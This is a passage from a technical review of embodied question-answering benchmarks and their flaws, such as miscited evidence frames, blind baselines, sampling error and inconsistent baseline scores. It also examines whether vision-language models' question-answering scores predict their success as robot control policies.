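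Supplying the evidence didn't help at all on whole-route counting questions. The questions are worded to cover the whole house, but the stored answers are based only on the sampled frames, so a robot that counted everything correctly along the way could still be marked wrong. Human annotators also found these answers unreliable.

Always giving the most common answer has a similar advantage across the full test. Pandey and colleagues answered each test question with the most frequent training answer for its family and got 49.4% right, four percentage points more than the closed-loop agent.

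### Two defects in the supplied evidence

The presence-change scores are low because the questions can cite frames that don't show the change. In one training example, the robot starts in front of a bed, which is in view in frames 0 and 1. The camera then turns away, and the bed is missing from frames 2 to 6. The stored answer to whether the bed was visible and later gone is "yes", which is correct. But the question cites only frames 0 and 1, which both show the bed and give no evidence that it later left view.

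Garg and colleagues traced this to their question program, which stores the first and last frames in which the object is visible and leaves out the later frame in which it is missing. Their check of the stored answers couldn't catch the mistake, because the answers were right. With the cited frames, the model did worse than a coin toss. The closed-loop score of 61.8% is much higher, but it is weak evidence of perception. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* trained a model on the benchmark and tested it without any memory, and it still scored 58.3%.

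The rooms-visited family has the opposite problem, because the number of images often reveals the answer. In 69 of the 116 questions, the number of cited frames equals the number of rooms. Answering with the number of images, without looking at them, therefore scores 59.5%, compared with 39.7% for always giving the most common answer. The model scored 67.2% with the cited frames and 68.1% with replay, but the extra eight or nine points over counting may not come from vision.

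The published counts don't support that reading. When a question cites three frames, the answer is four rooms in 24 cases and three rooms in 18. A rule that gives the most common answer for each number of frames would get 81 of the 116 questions right, or 69.8%, which is more than the model got right with either kind of evidence. The model had not been trained on these frequencies, so it may well have used the images, but its score can't show that it did. To test this, a designer could supply the same number of images for every question and then repeat the run with the images blanked out.

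The two defects shift the total in opposite directions. On the 582 questions that remain without the two families, the blind model scores 50.3%, the closed-loop agent 45.2% and the model with cited frames 60.0%. The main finding holds, and the advantage of supplied evidence over the agent's own images grows slightly, from 13.0 to 14.8 points. But the agent, which nearly tied the blind model at 45% on the full set, now trails it by 5.1 points.

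### How far the result extends

Garg and colleagues ran each condition once. If the questions were independent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be about 2.5 points, but it is probably larger because four questions share each episode. The 11.9-point gain from replay is well above that error, while the 1.1-point difference between replay and cited frames is below it.

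The stopping rule also penalised looking around. An episode ended after the robot took eight consecutive steps without changing position, and turning on the spot counted as a step. Each turn was 45 degrees, so one full rotation would end the episode. This rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes, so both the model and the rule contributed to the failure to reach any target.

It also doesn't show what current agents can do. *EmbodiedBrain* gives a 27-billion-parameter model a map and a memory, and the model found the requested kind of object in 81.1% of searches in scanned homes. The task is different because any object of the right kind counts, but a vision-language model can evidently steer a robot through a house.

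In the ProcTHOR runs, MomaGraph-R1, a more specialised model that a separate team had trained to describe scenes for robots, also reached no targets. Its program requested an answer only after the model signalled that it had finished, so it answered 128 of the 800 questions and got 54 right. That is 42.2% of the questions it answered but 6.8% of the whole test. A benchmark report should include both figures.

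### Keeping and using what the agent saw

Replay can't reveal forgetting, because it gives the model the relevant frames when the model answers. Two companion studies examined memory separately, using the same questions. For each episode, they built a scene graph that recorded the rooms, the objects in them and when each object came into view. They then had models answer from this record with a blank image.

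To measure how much of the evidence the record keeps, Pandey and colleagues wrote a small program with one fixed rule for each family of questions. For an order question, for example, it compares when the two objects first appear in the record. The share of questions it answers correctly is the record's "answerability". The program answered 97.5% correctly when the record was built from the simulator's log of the question frames, and 27.2% when a vision-language model described the images instead, or 37.4% after several repairs. Much of the evidence was therefore lost before any model tried to answer. The program counts ambiguous cases as wrong and never guesses, so its score isn't comparable with a model's accuracy.

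Better object recognition did not always preserve more of the evidence. One repair removed object categories that the model often reported by mistake. This raised the F1 score, which combines missed objects and false reports, from 48.8 to 56.3. But answerability fell from 36.2% to 35.2%, because some order questions needed the removed objects.

*Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* introduces a swap test for the last step, which is using the evidence. The researchers give the model the record from a different episode and count how many of its answers change. A model that relies on its record should do much worse with the wrong one. After training on the benchmark, the model scored 64.8% without a record and 75.9% with the record as text.

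The researchers then trained a version that received the record both as text and through a graph encoder. Swapping the text changed 203 of its 800 answers and lowered its score by 16.4 points. Swapping the encoded copy changed only 12 answers, and repeating the evaluation without a swap changed 9. The model had learned to ignore the encoded copy, but its overall accuracy of 76.9% did not show this.

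The text record helped almost only on questions about when the robot saw things. On the set questions, which include existence and counting, it added 0.2 points, because the model had already learned in training to answer 70.5% of them without it. Training also explains why this model, with no evidence, beat the untrained one with replay. A memory system trained on a benchmark needs to be compared with a blind baseline trained on the same data.

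### Lowering the score of unsupported answers

These tests need a reference route and several runs of each system. EXPRESS-Bench works with a single run. A judge model receives the question, the stored answer, the agent's answer and the last image the agent saw. It gives a mark σ from 1 to 5 for correctness and a mark δ of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the image supports the answer. Jiang and colleagues call the combined measure Exploration-Answer Consistency:

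C = (1/N) × Σ (σᵢ × δᵢ) / 5 × 100%

In one example, the agent correctly answers that the artwork in the living room is colourful, but its last image doesn't support the answer. It therefore scores 5 × 0 = 0. An agent that correctly describes white kitchen cabinets with the cabinets in view scores 5 × 1 = 5. Setting the second factor, δ, to 1 throughout gives C*, the score for the answer alone.

| System | Answer alone (C*) | With support (C) |
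|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, blind (2025) | 59.2 | – |
| Random exploration (2025) | 62.8 | 37.0 |
| Fine-EQA (2025) | 64.0 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, blind (2026) | 53.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, simple agent (2026) | 40.1 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with EviSeek (2026) | 63.1 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Fine-EQA (2026) | 67.1 | 49.9 |

The 2026 scores come from *EviSeek*. By answers alone, an agent that wandered at random in 2025 was about a point behind Fine-EQA, and both were only a few points ahead of a blind model. Counting support cost both agents more than a third of their points and widened Fine-EQA's lead to 3.6. The simple agent of 2026 did worse than the same model without images, which suggests that irrelevant views led it astray. (C* also flatters every system, because a completely wrong answer still earns 20%. On the LLM-Match scale, the blind 59.2%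 would be about 49%.)

The consistency score can identify individual lucky answers, even in free text, whereas the ProcTHOR conditions only allow totals to be compared. But a correct guess also gets full marks if the right object is in view, so C can't show that the agent used the image. And because the judge sees only the last image, an agent that saw the artwork, turned away and remembered it correctly can get zero. Correct "no" answers are also at risk, because the judge is instructed to give a δ of 0 if the object is not in the image, and even a good search for an absent lamp should end with an image that doesn't contain one.

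*EviSeek* avoids part of this in its tests on another benchmark, where the judge grades all the images the agent used for its answer and has no access to the answer itself. This also makes wrong answers more informative, because if the images contained the decisive evidence, the agent failed at interpreting it rather than at exploring.

### Fixed viewpoints against active movement

*E3VS-Bench* (Sakamoto, Miyanishi et al., 2026) tests a smaller movement, from a view that doesn't answer a question to one that does. For example, the agent might have to read an egg carton label that faces away from it. It can move the camera in any direction, including up and down, through detailed reconstructions of 99 real scenes. Annotators marked the views that answer each question, and the researchers removed questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without any image or from the starting view.

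They then compared fixed views with an agent that moves. A judge marks each answer from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.1 wrote the answers in all of these runs except the human ones:

| Condition | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.28 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses the movements | 2.79 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, started at an answerable view | 3.41 |
| No movement, answerable view supplied | 3.60 |
| People choose the movements | 3.53 |
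| People, answerable view supplied | 4.12 |

The most useful of these conditions starts the agent at a view from which it can answer the question, so it only has to recognise that it has seen enough. The agent scored 0.19 points lower there than with a fixed view, because it moved away from a good view or stopped at a worse one. It lost another 0.62 points when it had to find a good view itself, so most of the loss came from searching and a smaller part from not knowing when to stop. Neither the ProcTHOR conditions nor EXPRESS-Bench separates these two problems.

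On counting questions, Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 1.88, slightly below the 2.00 for random movement. GPT-5.1 reached only 2.88 even when given a view sufficient to answer the question, so better exploration alone wouldn't have been enough.

E3VS-Bench can't test memory, because the annotators kept only questions that a single image can answer. Its scores also agree only roughly with human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.54, or 0.615 when GPT-5.5 is the judge.

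A test with fixed views cannot show whether an agent benefits from choosing its views or just from having more of them. In *ESI-Bench*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) included a run with 30 views from a random route, equal to the agent's maximum number of steps. The random views often made answers worse, while active exploration improved them substantially. When given views from a correct sequence of actions, the models succeeded on most kinds of task, so Hong and colleagues attribute most failures to poor choices of action rather than poor vision.

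### An order of checks

A benchmark builder can catch most of these problems by running the cheap checks first:

1. Work out each stored answer again using only the frames that the model will receive. This would have caught the missing frame in the presence-change questions.
2. Score rules that ignore the images, such as the most common answer in each family and the number of images supplied.
3. Run one model without images and again with the right evidence, keeping the rest of the prompt the same and the number of images constant across questions. If the evidence makes little difference, repair the question family or leave it out.
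4. Run the agent and publish the targets it reached, the distance it travelled and the share of questions it answered, next to its accuracy. In a simulator, also check the log to see whether the decisive object ever came into view.
5. For questions where it did, swap the agent's memory with one from another episode and compare the number of changed answers with an ordinary rerun.

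## Comparing systems on the same benchmark

If system A answers 56% of the 500 HM-EQA questions correctly and system B answers 52%, A may be the better system, or the questions may happen to favor it slightly.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

If a system answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a system's score will usually be within about 4.4 points of what it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If two systems had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 3.2 points, because both scores vary. A gap of four points could then easily be due to chance.

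Two systems usually answer the same questions, which allows a sharper comparison. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help to decide which is better, so only the disagreements count:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 200 | 80 |
| A wrong | 60 | 160 |

If the systems were equally good, each of the 140 disagreements would be a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the observed split with that assumption:

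z = (80 − 60) / √(80 + 60) = 20 / 11.8 ≈ 1.7

The z value for this gap is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Equally good systems would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. If A and B had disagreed on only 60 questions, with 40 going to A and 20 to B, their scores would still be 56% and 52%, but z would be 2.6. Readers can't tell from the two percentages alone which case they are looking at, so researchers need to publish each system's answer to every question.

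The error printed next to a score often doesn't include the sampling error from using a limited number of questions. *FAST-EQA* (Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent scored 69.2 ± 0.7% on HM-EQA over three runs. The 0.7 describes how much the score varied when the agent repeated the same questions. The sampling error from having only 500 questions is larger, about 2.1 points.

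Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the agent and tested each version on 100 questions. The full agent got 76 right, and a version without the instruction to reason step by step got 72. Even if only four results changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Replacing the doorway rule lowered the score by nine, which is better evidence of an effect, but the difference is significant at the 5% level only if the two versions' results differed on at most 21 questions.

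Questions about the same building aren't fully independent, since one badly scanned room can cause several wrong answers. EXPRESS-Bench has about 12 questions per scene. If results within a scene have a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is about 1.4 times what the formula for independent questions gives.

### GraphEQA's results by category

The error grows quickly when a table splits the questions by type. HM-EQA has 80 counting questions, so a counting score near 50% has a standard error of 5.6 points. Without paired data, two systems would have to differ by more than 15 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

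*GraphEQA* (Saxena, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) compares the agent of the same name with two others. GraphEQA builds a graph of rooms and objects as it explores, and keeps the two past images most relevant to the question. SayPlanVision gets a graph of the whole building before it starts. Ren and colleagues built the third agent, Explore-EQA, for HM-EQA. The last row shows Explore-EQA with GPT-4o instead of its original model, Prismatic. Scores are percentages.

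| Agent | Existence | Counting | Identification | State | Location | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in HM-EQA | 108 | 80 | 81 | 101 | 130 | 500 |
| GraphEQA | 69.0 | 57.9 | 77.8 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| SayPlanVision | 63.3 | 44.4 | 75.0 | 43.4 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Explore-EQA | 56.5 | 46.2 | 59.2 | 46.5 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| Explore-EQA with GPT-4o | 56.4 | 44.2 | 32.5 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 46.4 |

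GraphEQA leads in every category. If all the agents answered every question, its lead over the original Explore-EQA would be about 1.9 standard errors on existence, 1.5 on counting and 2.7 on state.

But GraphEQA can't have answered all 80 counting questions. Getting 46 right would give 57.5% and 47 would give 58.8%, so no whole number of correct answers out of 80 gives its score of 57.9%, but 11 out of 19 does. Its five category scores fit categories of 29, 19, 18, 23 and 25 questions, which add up to 114, the size of a sample that Saxena and colleagues used for an error analysis. Explore-EQA's scores fit the full categories to within a tenth of a point. GraphEQA's category scores may therefore come from the smaller sample, but this is an inference from rounded figures, and its overall score of 63.5% doesn't match the 66.7% that those 114 questions would average. If the inference is right,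 GraphEQA's counting score has a standard error of 11 points, and its lead on counting could easily be chance.

"Success" also has a special meaning in this table, where an agent must be both correct and confident. GPT-4o scored only 6.6% under this rule when given the question without images. Guessing among four options would get at least 25% right, but unconfident guesses don't count as successes. These scores therefore shouldn't go in the same column as ordinary accuracy.

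For the error analysis, a person checked whether each correct answer was supported by what the agent saw. Unsupported correct answers made up 6.4% of results for GraphEQA, 16.7% for Explore-EQA and 24.6% for Explore-EQA with GPT-4o. When only supported correct answers are counted, GraphEQA leads the original Explore-EQA by 58.2% to 31.6%, a much wider gap than in the main results. This finding would be stronger if a second judge had checked the answers without knowing which agent produced them.

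### A table compares whole systems

An agent's score in a results table combines the effects of its vision-language model, its memory, its rules for exploring and stopping, and the wording of its prompts. These parts also depend closely on one another. As the last row above shows, Explore-EQA did worse with GPT-4o than with Prismatic, a seven-billion-parameter model, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which made the agent settle on an answer before it had explored enough. Ren and colleagues had designed Explore-EQA's stopping rule around a model whose probabilities they could read and calibrate.

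A fairer comparison gives both agents the same model:

| Model | Explore-EQA | GraphEQA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.4 | 63.5 | 17.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8 | 57.7 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.3 | 67.0 | 12.7 |

GraphEQA does better with all three models, so its advantage doesn't come from the choice of model. Some of the advantage may come from better input. In the simulator, GraphEQA built its graph from the dataset's own object labels, which Explore-EQA didn't have. This amounts to an oracle condition for object recognition. On a real robot, GraphEQA has to use an object detector, which makes mistakes.

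Removing one part of an agent at a time shows more about why it works. GraphEQA with GPT-4o fell from 63.5% to 53.1% when it could use only the current image, and to 13.6% when it had the graph but no images. Evidently, the graph guides the search and the answers come mostly from the images.

Zhai and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their own agent, MemoryEQA. With the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B, Explore-EQA scored 44.3%, GraphEQA 56.7% and MemoryEQA 59.9%. With GPT-4o, MemoryEQA scored 63.4%, almost the same as the 63.5% published for GraphEQA. MemoryEQA's small lead over GraphEQA therefore disappears with a stronger model, while both still score far above Explore-EQA.

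### One baseline, many scores

Explore-EQA appears in most tables as the system to beat, but its score on HM-EQA varies from paper to paper:

| Reported by | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | about 60% | 500 questions, all allowed steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | 58.4% | listed as an original result, with 52% of the allowed steps |
| Ren and colleagues | 56.2% | 200 test questions |
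| Saxena and colleagues | 51.7% | answer must be correct and confident |
| Zhai and colleagues | 51.5% | Prismatic, 75% of the allowed steps |
| Jiang and colleagues | 50.4% | run alongside their own agent, Fine-EQA |
| Zhai and colleagues | 47.4% | GPT-4o instead of Prismatic |
| Zhai and colleagues | 44.3% | Qwen2-VL-7B instead of Prismatic |

The 50.4% comes from a new run by Jiang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues list the 58.4% without the asterisk they use for results that other researchers reproduced, so they treat it as the original score. Ren and colleagues published their main results as curves of success against the number of steps, and 58.4% may be a point on one of these curves. The two figures therefore differ at least in who ran the agent, and probably in when it stopped.

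Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Eight points would be about 2.5 standard errors even if the two scores came from separate sets of 500 questions, and repeated runs on the same questions should vary less than runs on separate sets. Explore-EQA chooses its next destination partly at random, but most of this variation should average out over 500 episodes.

The score used for a baseline can reverse a conclusion. Jiang and colleagues reported 56.0% for Fine-EQA and 50.4% for Explore-EQA. Zhang and colleagues listed the same 56.0% for Fine-EQA but 58.4% for Explore-EQA, which makes Fine-EQA seem worse. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues is the better evidence because they ran both agents. *EmbodiedBrain* still used 58.4% as the baseline in November 2026. Its score of 77.6% is 19 points above that figure and 27 points above 50.4%.

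### Subsets, answer formats and omitted scenes

Two systems scored on the same benchmark may have been tested differently. *Efficient EQA* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) used only the first 100 HM-EQA questions, removed the answer options and had a language model mark the answers. In this version, Explore-EQA scored 39.0% and the paper's own agent scored 54.3%. These scores can reasonably be compared with each other, but not with multiple-choice results.

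OpenEQA's active form has 557 questions, but many researchers use a subset of 184 to save time and money. Saxena and colleagues used 113. They left out the ScanNet scenes, most of which are single rooms that need little exploration, and had a language model add answer options. GraphEQA scored 69.1% with the options and 53.6% without them. Zhai and colleagues ran it with Qwen2-VL-7B and free-text answers, and report 30.1%. Any of these three scores could accurately be listed in a table as GraphEQA's result on OpenEQA.

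Even when everything else matches, the 184 questions can give a different result from the full set. Kim and colleagues tested 3D-Mem, a system that condenses a recorded tour into a few informative images, in the episodic-memory form. It scored 54.6% on 1,623 questions but 45.4% on the 184-question subset. Sampling error on 184 questions is at most 3.7 points, so the subset is probably harder for this system. Leaving out 13 of the full 1,636 questions matters much less, because they would change the score by less than a point however the system answered them.

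A change of judge model can also reorder the weaker agents, as it did in the tests by Cai and colleagues.

### Step limits and memory

Agents generally answer more questions correctly when they can explore for longer. On HM-EQA, FAST-EQA used 65% of the allowed steps and MemoryEQA used 40%, so part of FAST-EQA's advantage in accuracy may come from exploring more. *ASENA* (2026) presents two versions of one agent. The "quality" version is not told to save steps, while the "efficient" version has a target of 30% of the usual allowance. Both have the same hard limit, so readers could not tell them apart from the limit alone.

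Steps aren't a reliable measure of time either. Zhang and colleagues timed several agents on the same processor, and FAST-EQA took 2.5 seconds per step while MemoryEQA took 15.9. In a home with a 30-step limit, FAST-EQA's 65% of the steps would take about 50 seconds, and MemoryEQA's 40% would take about 190 seconds.

The averages can also leave out the worst cases. Saxena and colleagues count steps only in successful episodes, so a long episode that ends in failure doesn't raise an agent's average. In their table, Explore-EQA's 18.7 steps are those before its most confident answer, although it kept going until the step limit. GraphEQA's 5.1 steps are those it took before stopping.

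Most tests also clear the agent's memory after each question. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) instead asks several OpenEQA questions in a row about the same place and lets the agent keep its memory. An agent that searched the kitchen for the first question may be able to answer the third without moving. This is closer to how a household robot would work, but it makes the result depend on the order of the questions.

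Developers can also use benchmark questions to improve an agent. *ASENA* has a pool of 398 of the 500 HM-EQA questions for this, which leaves 102. A score on those 102 would have a standard error of up to five points, while a score on all 500 would include questions used to improve the agent.

### Standings in late 2026

The table lists the highest scores that the papers discussed here report for each benchmark, and some scores close to them. It does not rank systems across benchmarks.

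| Benchmark | System | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM-EQA | *EmbodiedBrain* | 77.6% | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, about a fifth of the allowed steps |
| HM-EQA | FAST-EQA | 69.2% | GPT-4o for answers, three runs, 65% of the allowed steps |
| HM-EQA | GraphEQA | 67.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, object labels from the dataset |
| EXPRESS-Bench | *EmbodiedBrain* | 78.8 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
| EXPRESS-Bench | FAST-EQA | 68.7 | GPT-4o for answers, three runs, answer score only |
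| OpenEQA, active | *HIMM* | 65.6% | GPT-4o as both agent and judge |
| OpenEQA, active | 3D-Mem | 52.6% | 184 questions |
| OpenEQA, active | FAST-EQA | 49.0% | 184 questions, three runs |
| OpenEQA, episodic memory | SplatReasoner | 57.8% | GPT-4o, 1,623 questions |
| OpenEQA, episodic memory | 3D-Mem | 54.6% | GPT-4o, same 1,623 questions |

On HM-EQA, *EmbodiedBrain* leads FAST-EQA by 8.4 points, about three standard errors even without paired data, so it is very likely the stronger system on these questions. But it runs on a much newer model, so the gap doesn't show that its map and memory are better designed. FAST-EQA's lead over GraphEQA with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a 9% improvement, but that is relative, and the absolute difference is 5.7 points, less than two standard errors.

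Tables of EXPRESS-Bench results may give either of two scores, so readers also need to check which one is shown. One is for the answer alone, and the other, which is much lower, also requires the final image to support the answer. Zhang and colleagues give the answer-only score for Fine-EQA. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, people who had followed the reference route scored 84.0 for their answers alone.

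The two episodic-memory results for OpenEQA are more comparable because Kim and colleagues ran both systems on the same questions with the same model. SplatReasoner led by 3.2 points with GPT-4o but only 0.8 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The 0.8-point gap is well within sampling error, so the benefit of rendering new views may depend on the model that receives them. The active-form scores can't be used to rank systems because they come from different papers with different judges and sometimes different questions.

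None of these scores comes from the company that made the underlying model. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a third-party benchmark with its own questions about recorded observations, comes closest to comparing the main laboratories' models directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 57.7, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 56.6, and people averaged 85.9. These figures resemble the episodic-memory scores on OpenEQA, but they come from a different test and can't be added to that table. Both companies had released stronger models by December 2026.

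*Scaffolding Foundation Models into Physical-World Agents Pushes the Frontier of Long-Horizon Navigation* (2026) handles this problem sensibly. It copies most rival scores from other papers, labels that table "for context only", and bases its causal claims on its own controlled comparisons.

### What a report must state

For others to compare a score with their own, a report should give:

1. The identifiers of the questions used, including any scenes left out and the reason.
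2. The exact version of each model, the full prompts, and any benchmark questions used to train or adjust the agent.
3. Whether the agent saw answer options, what counted as success, and how the test treated abstentions.
4. For free-text answers, the judge's version and instructions.
5. The agent's starting positions and sensors, and any information that came from the simulator, such as object labels or an exact position.
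6. The step limit, the length of a step, the stopping rule, and the average number of steps over all episodes, including failures.
7. Whether the agent kept its memory between questions and, if so, their order.
8. The number of runs, with the variation between runs separate from the sampling error.
9. Which baseline scores the researchers copied and which they produced themselves, with the settings for each.
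10. Every system's answer to every question, so that others can run a paired test or mark the answers again with a new judge.

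## Whether question-answering scores predict success at acting

Testing a model with questions takes much less work than testing it on a robot. If models that answer questions about scenes better also control robots better, a designer could choose a model for a household robot by its question-answering scores instead of testing each candidate on the robot.

The claim matters most for vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build one by taking a VLM that can already answer questions and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

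### Nine models turned into robot policies

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on nine open VLMs in *VLM4VLA*. They converted each model into a robot policy in the same way, by adding one learnable token to the end of its input and a small network that turned the model's internal state at that token into the next few arm movements. These additions made up less than 1% of the parameters. They then trained each whole model to imitate recorded demonstrations. The policies received one camera image and the instruction, but no readings from the robot's joints.

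The tests used a simulated robot arm in three benchmarks:

- Calvin has chains of five tabletop tasks in a scene whose colours differ from those in training. The score is the average number of tasks completed, over 1,000 chains.
- SimplerEnv has four tasks with 24 trials each. The policies learn from recordings of a real robot and then act in simulation.
- Libero-Long, the hardest part of the benchmark Libero, has ten longer tasks with 50 trials each.

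| Model | Billions of parameters | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
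| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

Zhang and colleagues gave each model a single question-answering score and calculated its correlation r with each control score, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation was 0.839 for Calvin, −0.358 for SimplerEnv and −0.194 for Libero-Long. KosMos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv.

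The question-answering score is rough. For the six Qwen models, it is the average of 18 published benchmarks, which include VSI-Bench but also tests of mathematics and of reading text in images. The two PaliGemma models had results on only four suitable benchmarks, and KosMos-2 on one. Zhang and colleagues lowered these three scores to allow for the narrower coverage but did not publish the factor they used. The scores of three of the nine models therefore depend partly on judgement.

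The control scores also differ in precision. Seven of the nine Libero-Long scores lie between 43.0% and 46.8%. With 500 trials, each has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could produce that spread, and no predictor could have ranked those seven reliably. SimplerEnv, with 96 trials per model, has a standard error of up to five points. On Calvin, the standard error is about 0.05 tasks, and most of the differences between the Qwen models and the other three are far larger. The lack of a relation on SimplerEnv and Libero-Long may partly reflect scores too imprecise to distinguish the policies.

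Vision-language training still helped with control in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Three of the same networks completed 3.5 to 4.1 Calvin tasks per chain when pretrained, but only 1.1 to 1.8 when trained from random starting values.

### Raising a model's question-answering scores

Models with different scores also differ in age, size and training data, so a correlation can't show that better answers cause better control. The second experiment in *VLM4VLA* comes closer to testing this because it starts from a single model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL further on seven kinds of auxiliary data, turned each version into a policy, and tested it on Calvin.

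| Extra training | Main content | Change in Calvin score |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-3B (3.856 without extra training)** | | |
| RoboPoint | pointing to a described place | −0.073 |
| ViCA-332k | sizes, positions and distances in rooms | −0.009 |
| BridgeVQA | distance, size and depth between two objects | −0.091 |
| Robo2VLM | questions about real robot recordings | −0.096 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B (4.057 without extra training)** | | |
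| RoboBrain 2 | pointing, planning and drawing trajectories | −0.170 |
| Omni-Generation | producing images, depth maps and object outlines | −0.181 |
| VQA-Mix | spatial and general questions | −0.079 |

Training on ViCA-332k raised the model's score on VSI-Bench by about 15%, and training on Robo2VLM brought a 60% gain on that dataset's own test questions, but neither improved control. VQA-Mix includes training questions from EmbSpatial-Bench, the benchmark on which the small model tested by Du and colleagues had improved so much at "left" and "right".

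All seven changes are negative, but this is weak evidence of harm. The standard error of a difference is about 0.07 tasks if the runs are treated as separate samples, and only the two largest drops clearly exceed it. The seven results also share two baselines, so they are not independent. They are stronger evidence against a sizeable benefit. Question-answering scores had tracked control on Calvin, so if better answers helped on any benchmark, they should have helped on this one.

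One possible reason is that the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numbers for the language model, seems to need to change for robot control. When Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed during robot training, the Calvin score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 4.06 to 2.82 and that of PaliGemma-1 from 3.51 to 0.50. Keeping the word embeddings, the numbers that represent words, fixed made little difference.

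Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vision encoder had to change only because simulated images look unlike photographs. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements from real camera images, then froze the encoder and trained the policy as usual. SimplerEnv success was 27.6% without the first stage, 28.0% when the encoder was also frozen during that stage, and 45.7% when it was free to change. They conclude that features learned for answering questions lack details that control needs. However, the first stage used the same robot recordings as the later policy training, so part of the gain may come from letting the encoder learn the task earlier.

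### What eight models can establish

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *RoboBench*, a benchmark of 6,092 questions about robot tasks, grouped by ability. They compared eight VLMs' scores on six groups of questions with control scores on Calvin and Libero-Long. The group that best predicted control scores differed between those two benchmarks.

The middle column in this table is a new calculation from the scores Luo and colleagues published. It leaves out the two PaliGemma models.

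| Questions about | Calvin, all eight models | Calvin, six Qwen models | Libero-Long, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot type and viewpoint | 0.63 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Objects | 0.88 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| Spatial relations, timing and causes | 0.83 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Contact points and motion paths | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Where the robot should stand | 0.08 | −0.57 | −0.68 |
| Errors in execution | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

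To reach significance at the 5% level, a correlation across n models has to exceed

|r| = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For eight models, t is 2.447 and the threshold is 2.447 / √11.99 ≈ 0.71. Only the correlations for objects and for spatial relations, timing and causes on Calvin pass it. The 0.68 on Libero-Long, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that contact points and motion paths matter there, falls short, with a p-value of 0.065. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.94.

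The number of comparisons weakens the case further. If all twelve were independent and no real relation existed, at least one would still pass the 5% threshold about 46% of the time. Dividing 5% by twelve gives a stricter threshold of 0.42%. The correlation for objects passes it (p = 0.35%), but the one for spatial relations, timing and causes does not (p = 1.03%).

Even the correlation for objects mostly reflects a gap between two families of models. Both PaliGemma models scored 17% to 18% on these questions and completed the fewest Calvin tasks, while the Qwen models scored 41% to 52% and completed more. Among the Qwen models alone, scores and task completion weren't correlated, so the score wouldn't have helped a designer choose between them. The PaliGemma models may have scored low because they weren't trained to answer varied questions in a set format.

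The 0.94 correlation for questions about contact points and motion paths shows how misleading a small sample can be. Across all eight models, scores on the same questions have almost no correlation with performance on Calvin. The scores range only from 17% to 28%, and GPT-5.4 without images averaged 25.6% on all the questions of this kind, which Luo and colleagues describe as close to random. On Libero-Long, the correlation of −0.68 for questions about where the robot should stand shrinks to −0.17 without Qwen3-VL-2B.

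*RoboBench* and *VLM4VLA* both find a strong relation on Calvin and almost none on Libero-Long for general question answering or perception, so they don't really conflict. *RoboBench* omits SimplerEnv, where *VLM4VLA* found the most negative relation. It is not an independent confirmation, because its Calvin and Libero-Long scores match those in *VLM4VLA* for the same eight models after rounding. The only *VLM4VLA* model it leaves out is KosMos-2, whose results varied most between benchmarks. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) also uses control data from *VLM4VLA*, the SimplerEnv scores of eight models, but it looks for a different predictor in a model's internal features before any robot training.

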